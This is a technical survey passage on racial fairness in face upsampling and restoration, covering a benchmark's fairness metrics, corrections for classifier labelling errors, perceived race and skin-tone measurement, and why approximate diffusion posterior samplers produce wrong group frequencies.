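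Part of the improvement could come from FairFace's size instead of its balance, since it has more than four times as many photographs as UnfairFace. The benchmark has no balanced set of 20,000 photographs to separate the two effects. Size probably mattered little for the GAN-based methods, because the StyleGAN2 generator behind them produced about equally realistic faces from either set (5.89 for UnfairFace and 5.61 for FairFace on a standard realism score, where lower is better). The benchmark gives no such comparison for the diffusion models.

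### What "no method is fair" means here

Pearson's test rejected both RDP and PR for all five methods on both training sets, and Laszkiewicz and colleagues conclude that no method can be considered fair. But the failures differ greatly in size. With 1,400 outputs and seven groups, the test rejects PR whenever the PR distance is above 0.009. After balanced training, DDRM's PR distance is 0.04, well over that limit, but its Chebyshev distance is 0.06, so every group's share is within about six percentage points of the 14% it should have. After skewed training, its Chebyshev distance is 0.41, so one group, presumably White, makes up about 55% of the outputs.

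The result also depends on the number of faces tested. Sharief and colleagues note that a p-value keeps falling as the sample grows, even if the deviation stays the same. A small test set produces large distances by chance. If the outputs were independent draws from exactly the right mix, the chi-square distance would still average about 0.004 with 1,400 faces and 0.06 with 100. A distance of 0.04 is therefore clear evidence of a mismatch in this benchmark, but would be unremarkable in one with 100 faces.

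A larger problem is that Laszkiewicz and colleagues compare all outputs with equal shares. That is the right standard for a sampler trained on balanced data, but even a perfect sampler trained on UnfairFace should fail this test because of prior shift. In the two-group example, 79% of the outputs from the perfect sampler with an 80/20 prior were in A, although only half the users were. Its PR distance would be 0.33, and with 1,000 outputs its test statistic would be about 330. The figures for UnfairFace therefore combine the effect of the training data with any fault in the method.

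DDRM's rounded distances imply that about 92% of White faces kept their race and that about half of all other faces came out White. If the population were 80% White, close to the mix DDRM learned from, and the other six groups were equal in size, those rates would make about 84% of the outputs White. Of 1,000 people, roughly 60 White people would come out as another race and 98 others would come out White. These errors are not symmetric, but they are much closer to it than PULSE's ten to one on cats and dogs. So although DDRM has the worst PR score in the benchmark, it comes fairly close to proportional shares of White and other faces for a population like its training set. The smaller groups may still fare badly, since a method can hardly learn Southeast Asian faces from ten photographs.

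DDRM is still not a good choice for a service whose users are evenly mixed, because half of its non-White users would see a White face. But the score can't show whether this happens because DDRM samples badly or because it samples well from a skewed prior.

DDRM and posterior sampling are both meant to sample from the posterior, and both learned from the same photographs, so if both succeeded they would give roughly the same racial mix. But after training on UnfairFace, DDRM got the race wrong for 68% of the test faces and posterior sampling for 33%, so at least one of them isn't drawing from the posterior that its training set implies. Posterior sampling's lower error rate may come from the underweighted prior suspected earlier rather than from better sampling.

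With balanced training, the reference is correct for PR, so the rejections are evidence against the samplers, though classifier errors may contribute to them. The rejections are weaker evidence against the samplers on RDP, because even an exact sampler with equal priors can have unequal hit rates when some groups are easier to recognise than others, as in the earlier example with hit rates of 74% and 44%.

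The printed formula for RDP also contains a mistake. Laszkiewicz and colleagues define the distance with hit rates, but the estimator they print averages a loss that equals 1 for a miss, so it would compare error rates. Their results must come from hit rates. DDRM's average error rate on UnfairFace was 68%, so its seven error rates add up to about 4.76. Since no error rate can exceed 1, each group's share of that total must be between zero and 21%, which is at most 14 points from one seventh. The Chebyshev distance could therefore be at most 0.14, but the published value is 0.27. With hit rates, which add up to 2.24, a value of 0.27 corresponds to the hit rate of about 92% used above. Anyone who codes the formula as printed will get different numbers, and a method that fails for almost everyone will score as almost perfectly fair.

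### Inputs that carry no group information

Laszkiewicz and colleagues assessed CPR using the one case where they think the right answer is clear, an input meant to carry no information about race. They used seven averaged faces, one for each race, at only 4 by 4 pixels. They generated 100 outputs from each face, averaged the group shares over all seven, and calculated the same distances from equal shares.

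| Method | Trained on UnfairFace | Trained on FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 5.67 | 2.43 |
| Posterior sampling | 2.85 | 0.24 |
| DDRM | 5.20 | 0.08 |

When the models were trained on UnfairFace, most of their outputs were White. Judging by the Chebyshev distances, the share was about 97% for PULSE, 94% for DDRM and 71% for posterior sampling. With balanced training data, DDRM and posterior sampling came close to equal shares for every race except Black, which remained heavily underrepresented. PULSE no longer produced any White faces, and nearly all its outputs were labelled Southeast Asian or Latino. Balancing the data only changed which groups dominated PULSE's outputs, as one would expect from a search that returns whatever fits best.

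This form of the test can't include pSp and fair-pSp, because they return the same face every time. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried adding random noise to the averaged faces, and fair-pSp then had the lowest distance of the five methods after skewed training (1.21), while DDRM had the lowest after balanced training (0.13). They don't recommend the noisy version yet, because nobody knows how much noise to add or whether the same amount suits every method.

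A model trained on UnfairFace should also be compared with its training mix, not with equal shares. For an input without information about race, an exact sampler should match that mix and return White faces more than 80% of the time. Its chi-square distance from equal shares would be at least 3.5, so the benchmark would rank it below the posterior sampler that was tested, which scored 2.85. Relative to the training mix, DDRM and PULSE return too many White faces and posterior sampling returns too few. The shortfall fits the suspicion that the posterior sampler gives its prior too little weight.

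However, the averaged faces may be more informative than they look. Averaging 200 faces removes individual features, but the group's typical brightness and colour remain, even after the result is shrunk to 16 pixels. The average of the Black test faces is presumably darker than the other six. Real photographs also vary far more in lighting than averages do, so a sampler will have been trained on few inputs like these. The shortage of Black faces after balanced training is therefore a fault only if an exact posterior would produce more of them from these seven inputs, and nobody knows whether it would. A better test would use many ordinary inputs with the colour information removed, and compare the outputs with the originals.

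### Newer tests

Nobody appears to have replicated the benchmark directly. The closest later study concerns compression, which also forces a network to rebuild a face from very little information. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) trained nine neural compression models on faces of 64 by 64 pixels. At the lowest setting, each face takes up about ten bytes. They labelled visible features such as skin type, eye shape and hair type, then measured how often a classifier still found the right label after compression. They defined bias as the largest gap in this rate between racial groups. Like RDP, this measure compares success rates and ignores which wrong labels the classifier assigns.

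Ordinary image-quality scores hardly differed between races, but as the files got smaller, skin-type accuracy fell sharply for African faces and stayed fairly stable for the other groups. Human annotators confirmed that the change was partly real, since their accuracy in identifying the original skin type of African faces fell by 32%. The ranking of the methods depended on the feature. Diffusion models had the largest gap for skin type and the smallest for eye shape, while the one GAN-based model had the reverse, so a benchmark that scores only race could miss these differences.

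Balanced training data helped less consistently in this study than in the upsampling benchmark. Training on FaceARG, which has roughly equal numbers of faces from four racial groups, narrowed the gap at moderate file sizes. Training on FairFace, which improved every upsampler, didn't narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. A gap remained even when the training set contained only African faces, and shrank to a low level only when all of those faces had the darkest skin type. *Gone With the Bits* suggests that balancing races leaves skin types unbalanced within each race, so the model still drifts towards the most common type. Balancing training data, like RDP, therefore depends on which groups are listed.

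*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (August 2026) is a benchmark that measures whether face-recognition software still matches a compressed face to the right person. At about a kilobyte per face, its learned compressor did not change the existing gap between skin tones, whereas the older JPEG 2000 format widened it. The comparison covers only about 105 people, and the estimates of how much the gap widened are imprecise. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, a benchmark from the same month, finds little or no bias by gender or skin tone in how well most models carry out a requested edit, but significant gender bias in every model's overediting on CelebA photographs. Neither benchmark reports how often people from one group come out looking like another, so the 2021 and 2024 experiments are still the main evidence on that question.

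## How far do errors in labelling people distort the counts?

All of these counts depend on labels that a classifier or a few human raters gave to the outputs, and some of those labels are wrong. The errors rarely cancel out, so they bias the counts in a direction that depends on the classifier's error rates. A tester who knows those rates can correct most of the bias.

### From 20% to 24% and back

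Suppose a generator makes 1,000 faces, 800 in group A and 200 in group B, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of the A faces and 80% of the B faces. It labels 160 B faces and 80 A faces as B, for a total of 240, so B's measured share is 24% instead of 20%. The classifier overcounts B because group A is four times as large, so even its lower error rate produces more wrong labels.

Let t be the share of B faces that the classifier labels B (80% here), f the share of A faces that it labels B (10%), p the true share of B and r the reported share. Then

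r = t·p + f·(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (r − f) / (t − f) = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

This classifier would label 80% of the outputs as B if all of them were in B, and would still label 10% as B if none were. Uncorrected counts can therefore make a generator that erases a small group look much better than it is.

Labelling errors also distort hit rates. If half of the people in each group come out in their own group, the measured hit rate is 55% for A and 45% for B, and the gap is ten points whatever hit rate the groups share. In the population of 800 and 200, copying the posterior produces about 152 errors in each direction, but the labels would give about 187 errors from A to B and 147 from B to A. McNemar's statistic is then 4.8, so a symmetric generator would fail the test. Applying the correction to each row of the table separately recovers the true numbers.

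With several groups, the tester needs a confusion matrix M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is the share of faces in group j that the classifier labels i. If p is the vector of true shares, the reported shares are r = M·p, so p = M⁻¹·r. The same algebra estimates the mix of users under prior shift, and it can return negative shares.

The correction becomes unstable when the classifier can hardly distinguish two groups. With two groups, it multiplies any error in the reported share by 1/(t − f). That factor is 1.4 in the example, but it would be 5 for a classifier that is right on 60% of each group. With 1,000 outputs, correction would then increase the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 15. If a classifier labels 55% of East Asian faces and 45% of Southeast Asian faces as East Asian, and the rest as Southeast Asian, the factor is 10. The estimated split between the two groups is then almost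 worthless, although their combined share may still be accurate.

### A gender classifier with 97% accuracy

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) measured this distortion for two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. Crowd workers labelled about 9,000 faces from each. By these labels, women made up 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces. A classifier with about 97% accuracy (94.7% on women and 98.3% on men) gave a share of 61.0%, an error of 3.2 percentage points, or 4.98% of the true share.

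Their method, CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), uses the two-group formula above with accuracy rates measured on real photographs. Here it gives (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638, which reduces the relative error to 0.62%. The correction helped more with a weaker classifier, which labelled 80% of women and 92% of men correctly. That classifier put the share of women at 53.2%, which looks close to balance, and CLEAM raised the estimate to 63.6%.

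Even very accurate classifiers can distort the share of a small group. One sex made up 18.6% of the faces that the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion produced for a neutral prompt. Labelling the faces with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave a share of 20.3%, although CLIP's average accuracy was 98.7%. CLIP mislabelled 2.5% of the larger group, which added two percentage points to the smaller group's share.

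A narrow confidence interval does not protect against labelling errors. For StyleGAN2, the uncorrected interval ran from 60.2% to 61.8% and missed the true share. CLEAM also applies its formula to both ends of the interval, which gave 62.9% to 64.6%.

Teo and colleagues also note that three earlier methods for making GANs fairer had claimed relative improvements of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, all smaller than the 4.98% measurement error. This casts doubt on the claims but doesn't refute them. If a classifier labels images from two generators with the same error rates, the measured shares rise and fall with the true ones, so most real improvements will still show up. Near balance, though, the classifier can rank the generators in the wrong order. The classifier with 97% accuracy would measure a true share of 52% as 50% and a true share of 50% as 48%, so the balanced generator would look worse.

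Black box shift estimation, an existing correction for prior shift, left errors of 3% to 4% in the same tests. Teo and colleagues suspect this is because it assumes that appearance within each group stays the same. But CLEAM needs a similar assumption, because it applies error rates measured on real photographs to generated ones.

### What later work has added

CLEAM handles only attributes with two values. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of software that guesses race from names, uses a full confusion matrix with an extra column for people who get no label. It compares the guesses with the self-reported race of about 20,000 voters in North Carolina. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 89% of the voters it labelled within the study's four categories, but it left 75% of Black voters unlabelled, compared with 18% of Hispanic voters. Counting its labels gave a Black share of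 9.7% instead of the self-reported 25%.

Tests on faces can leave people out of the count in the same way when software finds no face in an output. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, discarded such images from text-to-image models and generated replacements. In a restoration test, replacing failed outputs would hide the failures and make the results look better than they were for a group whose faces often come out garbled.

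*Who Gets Counted?* also tests adding up the probabilities for each group instead of giving each person the most likely label, so that a 30% chance of being in a group counts as 0.3 of a person. For one tool, this reduced the error in the Black share from 2.8 points to 0.3. With a tool that used only surnames, the error was still about 10 points, so the method's accuracy depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

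*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) checked classifiers on generated faces, using prompts such as "a group of three Black women" so that the intended race of every face was known. On 1,832 faces, FairFace's classifier and CLIP matched the intended race 95% to 96% of the time, and DeepFace, another face-analysis tool, did so 88% of the time. Accuracy is probably lower on restored faces, because a generator prompted for a specific race is likely to produce a clear example, while a face rebuilt from a blurred photograph may well be ambiguous.

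### Restored faces

The upsampling benchmark by Laszkiewicz and colleagues relied on FairFace's classifier, which is right about 71% of the time on FairFace's own photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, also tested it on photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests, with very different results for different groups:

| Group | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| White | 93% |
| Black | 82% |
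| East Asian | 76% |
| Middle Eastern | 74% |
| Indian | 61% |
| Southeast Asian | 38% |
| Latino | 25% |

Classifier errors of this size could account for most of the racial mismatches in the benchmark's better results. If an upsampler always returned a new face of the right race, and the classifier labelled 71% of these faces correctly, the benchmark would report the wrong race for 29% of them. It reported 31% for posterior sampling after balanced training. If the classifier had that same 71% accuracy on these outputs and spread its mistakes evenly over the other labels, about 97% of the outputs would be the right race, not 69%. But if the outputs were as easy to label as the test photographs, all of which the classifier gets right, the true figure would be 69%. The published figures aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

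Labelling errors account for less of the shortfall in the worst results. DDRM had a reported hit rate of 32% after skewed training, and the same correction raises it only to 41%.

Blur makes the classifier's accuracy on restored faces even harder to estimate. *Analyzing Covariate Influence on Gender and Race Prediction from Near-Infrared Ocular Images* (2018) found that blurring eye images reduced the accuracy of race prediction faster than that of gender prediction, which suggests that the cues for race are finer. Gender prediction can also suffer. In *Coarse Attribute Prediction with Task Agnostic Distillation* (2025), a standard face-recognition model became much worse at recognising men in two collections of low-quality images. Neither study used restored faces, but Laszkiewicz and colleagues noticed that the diffusion methods, when trained on mostly White faces, produced less blur for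 White faces than for others. The classifier's error rates may therefore differ between groups in ways that tests on sharp photographs would not reveal.

The benchmark kept only test faces that the classifier labelled correctly. This removes labelling errors in the originals but not in the outputs, and it changes the sample. At the accuracies in the table, the filter would keep 93% of White faces but only 25% of Latino ones. The remaining Latino faces would be those that best fit the classifier's category, and probably the easiest to restore with the same label. The benchmark may therefore overstate the hit rates for the groups that the classifier recognises worst.

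A better remedy is to have people label a random sample of the restored faces and calculate the confusion matrix from that sample. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 faces from each group.

### Perceived race and the choice of groups

Accuracy in these studies means agreement with annotators. For FairFace, three crowd workers labelled each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted any label that at least two of them chose. If all three disagreed, three more people labelled the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped it if those three also disagreed. The dataset therefore contains few of the most ambiguous faces, which are the ones a restorer is most likely to produce from an ambiguous input.

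A generated face has only a perceived race, so comparing it with the self-identified race of the person in the original would mix two measures. Suppose a man who identifies as Latino usually looks White to strangers. An upsampler that reproduced his face exactly would count as having changed his race. A test of restoration should use perceived race for both the original and the restored face, and those who report the results should state that they measure how strangers see people.

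Some groups are nearly impossible to count by labelling people in pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) points out that a picture rarely contains enough evidence to label someone non-binary, and that annotators of one large dataset used that label for less than 1% of people. A generator could therefore change the appearance of every non-binary person without affecting the count.

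Human raters also disagree about race. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, had two members of their team label 300 generated faces. They agreed at 0.786 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them almost as well, at 0.715 on average. But for the Hispanic category, agreement among all three raters was only 0.463 on a similar measure, and most of the disagreements were over whether a face was Hispanic or White.

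Wei and colleagues had similar results with 19 raters, who correctly labelled 89% to 97% of White, Black and Asian faces but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern ones. They merged those three groups into "Others". Merging makes labels more reliable. FairFace's classifier, for instance, correctly labels 88% of Asian faces if East and Southeast Asian count as one group.

But merging groups also hides errors within the new group. When Wei and colleagues added emotions to their prompts, the share of "Others" fell by 10 points for surprise and rose by 5 for anger. They didn't interpret these changes because they couldn't tell which of the three groups was responsible. In restoration, the choice between coarse and fine labels can also determine whether a generator satisfies RDP, which can hold for one list of groups and fail for another.

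### Skin tone as an alternative

Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, and software can do it without annotators. A dermatologist devised the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and it distinguishes light tones better than dark ones. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and covers dark skin better.

Kärkkäinen and Joo rejected skin tone for FairFace because it depends heavily on lighting, varies widely within each group, and is one-dimensional, while race is multidimensional. In their photographs, skin tone did not separate East Asian from White faces. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried automatic estimates of skin tone on the same dataset and found them inconsistent and unreliable.

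Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background changed the measured skin tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. That error is large compared with the biggest difference between the two image generators in the study, which was about 1.6 steps. Balestri corrected for lighting by treating the brightest part of the background as white, and excluded eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips from the measurement. However, many of the generated women wore blush, which the software still measured as darker skin.

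In restored images, a simple colour measurement of skin tone could miss the error that made the Obama image notorious. An upsampler that fits its input must reproduce the average colour of every block of pixels, so the face in the output has almost the same average colour as the face in the original. If a dark-skinned man in ordinary light comes out as a light-skinned man in shadow, the measurement will barely change. Measurements that correct for lighting might catch the error, but only if they can distinguish dark skin from shadow.

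### Counting anyway

Labelling faces at all also raises an ethical objection. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* warns that systems using perceived gender can directly harm people by misgendering them. Mucher and colleagues accept that race has no ground truth, especially in generated faces, but defend using it in audits. They distinguish classifying people to hand out benefits or burdens from classifying images to investigate a system, and note that US law has long accepted tests for discrimination in housing and employment. Their defence seems right for audits that publish totals and keep no labels for individuals. Without counts, an upsampler could still change people's apparent race, and the changes would be harder to prove.

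Imperfect labels are good enough to detect large failures, such as half of all non-White faces coming out White, but they are a poor basis for declaring a generator fair or ranking two generators a few points apart. An audit should therefore publish its confusion matrices and both the raw and corrected shares.

The intervals should cover uncertainty about the classifier as well as the generator. In the opening example, 1,000 outputs give a corrected share of 20%, plus or minus 4 points, if the classifier's error rates are known exactly. If those rates are estimated from 250 hand-labelled faces per group, the margin is 6 points. CLEAM's intervals leave out the uncertainty about the classifier.

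An audit should also report results for both fine and merged groups and, for each group of originals, the number of outputs without a label. At least two people should label a sample of the outputs without seeing the originals, and the audit should report their agreement separately for each group. A second classifier cannot replace them, because different programs often make the same mistakes. In *Who Gets Counted?*, when the most accurate traditional tool got a voter's race wrong, the three language models were right on only 11% to 21% of the names they labelled.

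## Why do practical diffusion samplers miss the right frequencies?

After the same training, posterior sampling and DDRM produced such different racial mixes that at least one of them can't have been sampling from the posterior. Both use denoising networks, which generate images well when there is no input, but problems arise when a sampler has to account for an input before the image is finished.

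### Judging an unfinished image

Many photographs could lie under the same noisy image, so the best prediction a diffusion model's network can make of the clean version is their average, weighted by probability. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise, moves slightly towards the network's prediction, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats. The predictions start as a blur of many faces and gradually sharpen into a single face.

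Write xₜ for a half-denoised image that still contains noise of variance σₜ², and x̄ₜ for the clean image the network predicts from it. The prediction gives the gradient that the sampler needs:

∇log p(xₜ) = (x̄ₜ − xₜ) / σₜ²

To condition on an input y, Bayes' rule adds a second gradient, ∇log p(y | xₜ). For a clean image, the likelihood is easy to calculate: shrink the image and compare it with the input. For a half-denoised image it is

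p(y | xₜ) = ∫ p(y | x) p(x | xₜ) dx

This is the probability that a clean image x would have produced the input, averaged over every x that xₜ could still become. Estimating it directly requires finishing the denoising many times at every step. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, call this computationally prohibitive for high-dimensional images.

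The usual shortcut, which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2023 as diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), evaluates the likelihood only at the predicted clean image:

p(y | xₜ) ≈ p(y | x̄ₜ)

*Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (Geyfman, Draxler et al., 2026) describes this as computing the cost of the average image instead of averaging the cost over the possible images. The two results can differ a lot. Suppose the input has a brightness of 0.55, and the half-denoised image could become either a face with brightness 0.8 or one with brightness 0.3. An even blend of the two has a brightness of 0.55 and matches the input perfectly, although neither face does. The shortcut therefore favors half-denoised images that could still become either face.

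Other samplers use different shortcuts. One family replaces the possible clean images with a bell curve around the prediction. According to Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025), in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, Jalal and co-workers use a cruder shortcut that treats the noisy image as if it were already clean. This gives the input too much influence while the image is still very noisy, which would fit the suspicion that their face sampler underweights its prior. DDRM belongs to a group of methods that insert noisy versions of the known information during generation. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, say that these methods also sample from an approximation.

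### A toy case with two possible originals

Suppose that every original is a single number, −1 for 80% of people and +1 for 20%. The input is the original plus random noise with a variance of 1. An input of 0 is equally far from both values and favours neither, so the posterior is still 80/20. Every xₜ can only become −1 or +1, and both are equally likely to produce this input. The true p(y | xₜ) is therefore constant, its gradient is zero, and the input should have no effect on the sampler.

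The shortcut rewards predictions near 0. The prediction starts at −0.6, the average of all originals, so the reward pushes it towards the minority. For example, at a half-denoised value of 0 with a noise variance of 1, the model's own gradient is −0.6, towards the majority. The shortcut adds 0.38 towards the minority, when it should add nothing.

With exact gradients and very small steps, one can calculate where the outputs end up. Call the prediction m. Without an input, m moves at random from −0.6, with no tendency to rise or fall, until it reaches −1 or +1. Its average has to stay at −0.6, so it ends at +1 in 20% of runs. The shortcut adds a drift of y − m, measured relative to the size of the random movements, and the chance of ending at +1 becomes

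∫ from −1 to −0.6 of exp((m − y)²) dm, divided by ∫ from −1 to 1 of exp((m − y)²) dm

| Input | Correct share at +1 | Share with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 0 | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| 1 | 64.9% | 68.6% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 87.4% |

The error favours the minority for inputs 0 and 1 and the majority for −1 and 2, so a faulty sampler doesn't necessarily favour the majority, whereas a search for the best guess usually does. Averaged over the inputs expected from this population, the minority's share of the outputs is about 21%. A test of PR would need thousands of outputs to detect so small a difference from its true share, even though the sampler violates CPR by almost seven percentage points for an input of 0.

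Replacing the two possible originals with a bell curve with the right mean and spread reduces the error. Under Burns and Fridovich-Keil's update for this method, the share at +1 for an input of 0 is about 24%. The bell curve still puts much of its weight near 0, where there are no originals.

### Why later steps don't correct the shares

The shortcut becomes more accurate as the noise falls, because xₜ can become only one of the two originals and the prediction is close to that original. But by then the sampler has settled on a group. The remaining steps follow local gradients, and, as with plain Langevin dynamics, the gradient near one cluster contains no information about how much weight that cluster should have.

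A sampler could still correct the shares by moving between clusters often enough, but the space between them is nearly empty, so it rarely crosses. If the originals in the toy case form two narrow bell curves around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the density halfway between them is about five millionths of the density at the larger peak. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is about 2 in 10²². Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems via Diffusion-Based Priors*, call this difficulty metastability and give it as the main reason that traditional random-walk samplers struggle with complicated posteriors. Extra Langevin steps at the end can make each face look more realistic while leaving almost every face in the group it was already in.

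The intermediate noise levels therefore largely determine the group shares, and the shortcut is least reliable at those levels. A sampler can produce flawless faces in the wrong proportions, and inspecting any single output would not reveal the error.

### Testing samplers against a known answer

Recent tests of diffusion samplers use artificial problems with a known posterior. The benchmark by Zach and colleagues generates one-dimensional signals whose values change by random jumps. Gibbs sampling, an established method that redraws some of the unknowns at a time from exact formulas, produces reference samples from the true posterior for these signals. The benchmark covers four tasks: removing noise, undoing blur, filling in missing values, and reconstructing a signal from some of its frequencies. It measures how far a sampler's average output is from the best possible estimate, and whether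 the sampler's probabilities are calibrated.

The design can also separate errors in the denoiser from errors in how the sampler handles the input. Gibbs sampling can replace the trained network with a practically perfect denoiser, which leaves mostly the second kind. With that denoiser and no input, the generated signals reproduced the intended distribution of jumps almost perfectly. This supports the view that removing noise in steps is sound and that conditioning is the weak point. Zach and colleagues also warn that a common test, in which the originals form a few bell curves, can make samplers look better than they are, because real data contain more extreme values. This warning also applies to the toy case above.

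Geyfman and colleagues proved in February 2026 that more computation can't remove the error. The true p(y | xₜ) is an average over several clean images, so it is lower than the best-fitting image's likelihood unless all of them fit equally well. The shortcut gives the best-fitting image's likelihood whenever the prediction coincides with that image, so it must be wrong somewhere. They also showed that the bell-curve version fails at every noise level in an example close to the toy case, with two equal clusters and an input halfway between them. The theorems are about the estimated likelihood and don't quantify the resulting error in group shares, which may be small for some inputs and large for others.

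People who run these samplers often multiply the likelihood gradient by a factor to make the outputs fit the input more closely. In a second theorem, Geyfman and colleagues prove that this doesn't produce samples from the posterior with a correspondingly stronger likelihood, even when the original gradient is exact. Combined with the shortcut, the factor can make the frequencies much less accurate. In the toy case with an input of 0, a factor of four raises the share at +1 from 27% to 43%. The correct share is still 20%, because strengthening the likelihood doesn't change the shares when both values fit the input equally well.

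The diagnosis that Burns and Fridovich-Keil published in May 2026 shows where in the process such errors arise. They treat the prior as a finite list of N originals, each equally common. The posterior weight of original xᵢ is then simply

wᵢ = p(y | xᵢ) / Σⱼ p(y | xⱼ)

and the correct distribution at every noise level is a sum of bell curves with those weights. Burns and Fridovich-Keil compared this reference with two versions of DPS and two bell-curve methods, on small artificial problems and with exact gradients for the prior, so that poor training couldn't be to blame.

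Even when the input left only one plausible cluster, the bell-curve methods sometimes returned values from clusters that didn't fit it. They tended to settle on a cluster too early. When the input was a nonlinear function of the original, DPS missed some clusters and gave others the wrong weight. In at least one case it sampled a minority cluster too often, as in the toy case. Tuning the likelihood strength by hand improved some of the weights, but setting it too high could collapse the output into a single cluster, sometimes one that the true posterior didn't contain.

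None of these experiments counted demographic groups on faces, but the formula for the weights suggests a way to do so. Adding up wᵢ over the training faces in one group estimates that group's posterior share for a given input, which is the quantity that makes CPR so hard to check. This should work for inputs of one or a few pixels, which many training faces match. For a colour image of 16 by 16 pixels with little noise, nearly all the weight would fall on the closest training face, and the estimate would be useless.

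### Repairs and their cost

Geyfman and colleagues propose estimating the average that the shortcut avoids. At each step, their method draws K possible clean images from the half-denoised one and averages their likelihoods. In the toy case, every draw is −1 or +1 and both have the same likelihood, so the false push towards 0 disappears. In general, the bias vanishes as K grows. A sampler with N steps must run the network K·N(N − 1)/2 times. With 100 steps and ten draws, this takes 49,500 runs, compared with about 100 for ordinary generation. Limiting each draw to five denoising steps would reduce the total to roughly 5,000, but the draws would then be approximate as well.

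The method sampled accurately on a set of Bayesian inference problems and achieved record pixel accuracy in reconstructing images of black holes. The first result is the relevant one here, because pixel accuracy is a poor measure of whether a sampler gets the frequencies right.

Chen and colleagues propose another repair, which runs many half-finished images side by side. Each image carries a weight that corrects for the difference between the path it followed and the path the exact equations require, and the program periodically copies images with high weights and drops those with low ones. They prove a bound on the distance from the true posterior that depends on how well the network was trained and on the number of images. In tests that include FFHQ faces, they report more accurate reconstructions than existing methods. But a method can reconstruct faces more accurately on average and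 still give a small group the wrong share of its outputs. The number of images matters most for such a group, because a small set may contain nobody from it.

A designer can also avoid the intractable likelihood by training a network on pairs of inputs and originals, so that it takes the input directly and learns the gradient of the posterior. Zach and colleagues note that such networks typically get worse when the measurement conditions change. That may be acceptable for a phone whose camera and scale factor are fixed, but the network would still learn the demographic mix of its training pairs.

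### Some posteriors have no fast sampler

Rejection sampling is a simple method that needs no approximation of the likelihood. It generates a face without using the input, accepts it with a probability that falls as the face's shrunken version gets further from the input, and tries again after each rejection. In the toy case with an input of 0, it would accept −1 and +1 equally often and return exactly the right mix. But an input of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values. If a random face had a one-in-two chance of matching each value independently, the method would need around 10²³¹ attempts.

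Gupta and colleagues prove that no general method can entirely avoid this kind of long computation, provided that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but takes impractically long to invert for typical outputs, and most of cryptography depends on the assumption that such functions exist. The idea of the proof can be illustrated with pictures whose top half shows a random string of black and white pixels, s, and whose bottom half shows f(s), where f is a one-way function. Such a picture is easy to generate by choosing s and computing f(s). But a posterior sampler given only the bottom half would have to produce a top half that matches it, which means inverting f.

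The full proof encodes f(s) in tiny shifts that vanish under heavy noise, so that a diffusion model can represent these pictures at every noise level. A diffusion model can generate the resulting data quickly, but every posterior sampler needs more than polynomial time on it, even if it may fail on a tenth of the inputs. This includes methods that follow many images in parallel, which would need more than polynomially many images. A second theorem makes the stronger assumption that inverting some one-way function on m bits takes time exponential in m. Posterior sampling from m measurements then also takes exponential time in the worst case, and rejection sampling is close to the best possible method.

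Faces are very different from these pictures. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their data are not very "nice", and say that any positive theory will have to make assumptions about the data. In their construction, it is hard to find even one original that fits the input, whereas PULSE finds a matching face in about five seconds. The difficulty with faces is returning the matches in the right proportions, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that is hard for photographs. It does rule out a fast sampler that is guaranteed to work for every prior, so a claim that some fast sampler preserves group frequencies needs evidence from faces.

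The stronger assumption has had less support since October 2026, when an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each, and the hypothesis held that solving it takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, the new algorithm takes time roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)), where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model found independently.

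Fortnow doesn't discuss one-way functions, but some consequences for them are easy to work out. Inverting a function is a satisfiability problem in which the unknown input bits are the variables and the output bits supply the conditions. If each output bit depends on only a few input bits, the only variables are the m input bits, and the new algorithm solves the problem in less than exponential time. Gupta and colleagues had suggested such functions as candidates for extending their results to shallow networks, but these functions can no longer support the exponential version. A more complicated function needs extra variables for the intermediate steps of its computation. With m² variables, the new algorithm would be slower than trying all 2^m inputs. The second theorem's assumption could therefore still be true, but only for functions too complicated for the algorithm to invert in less than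 exponential time.

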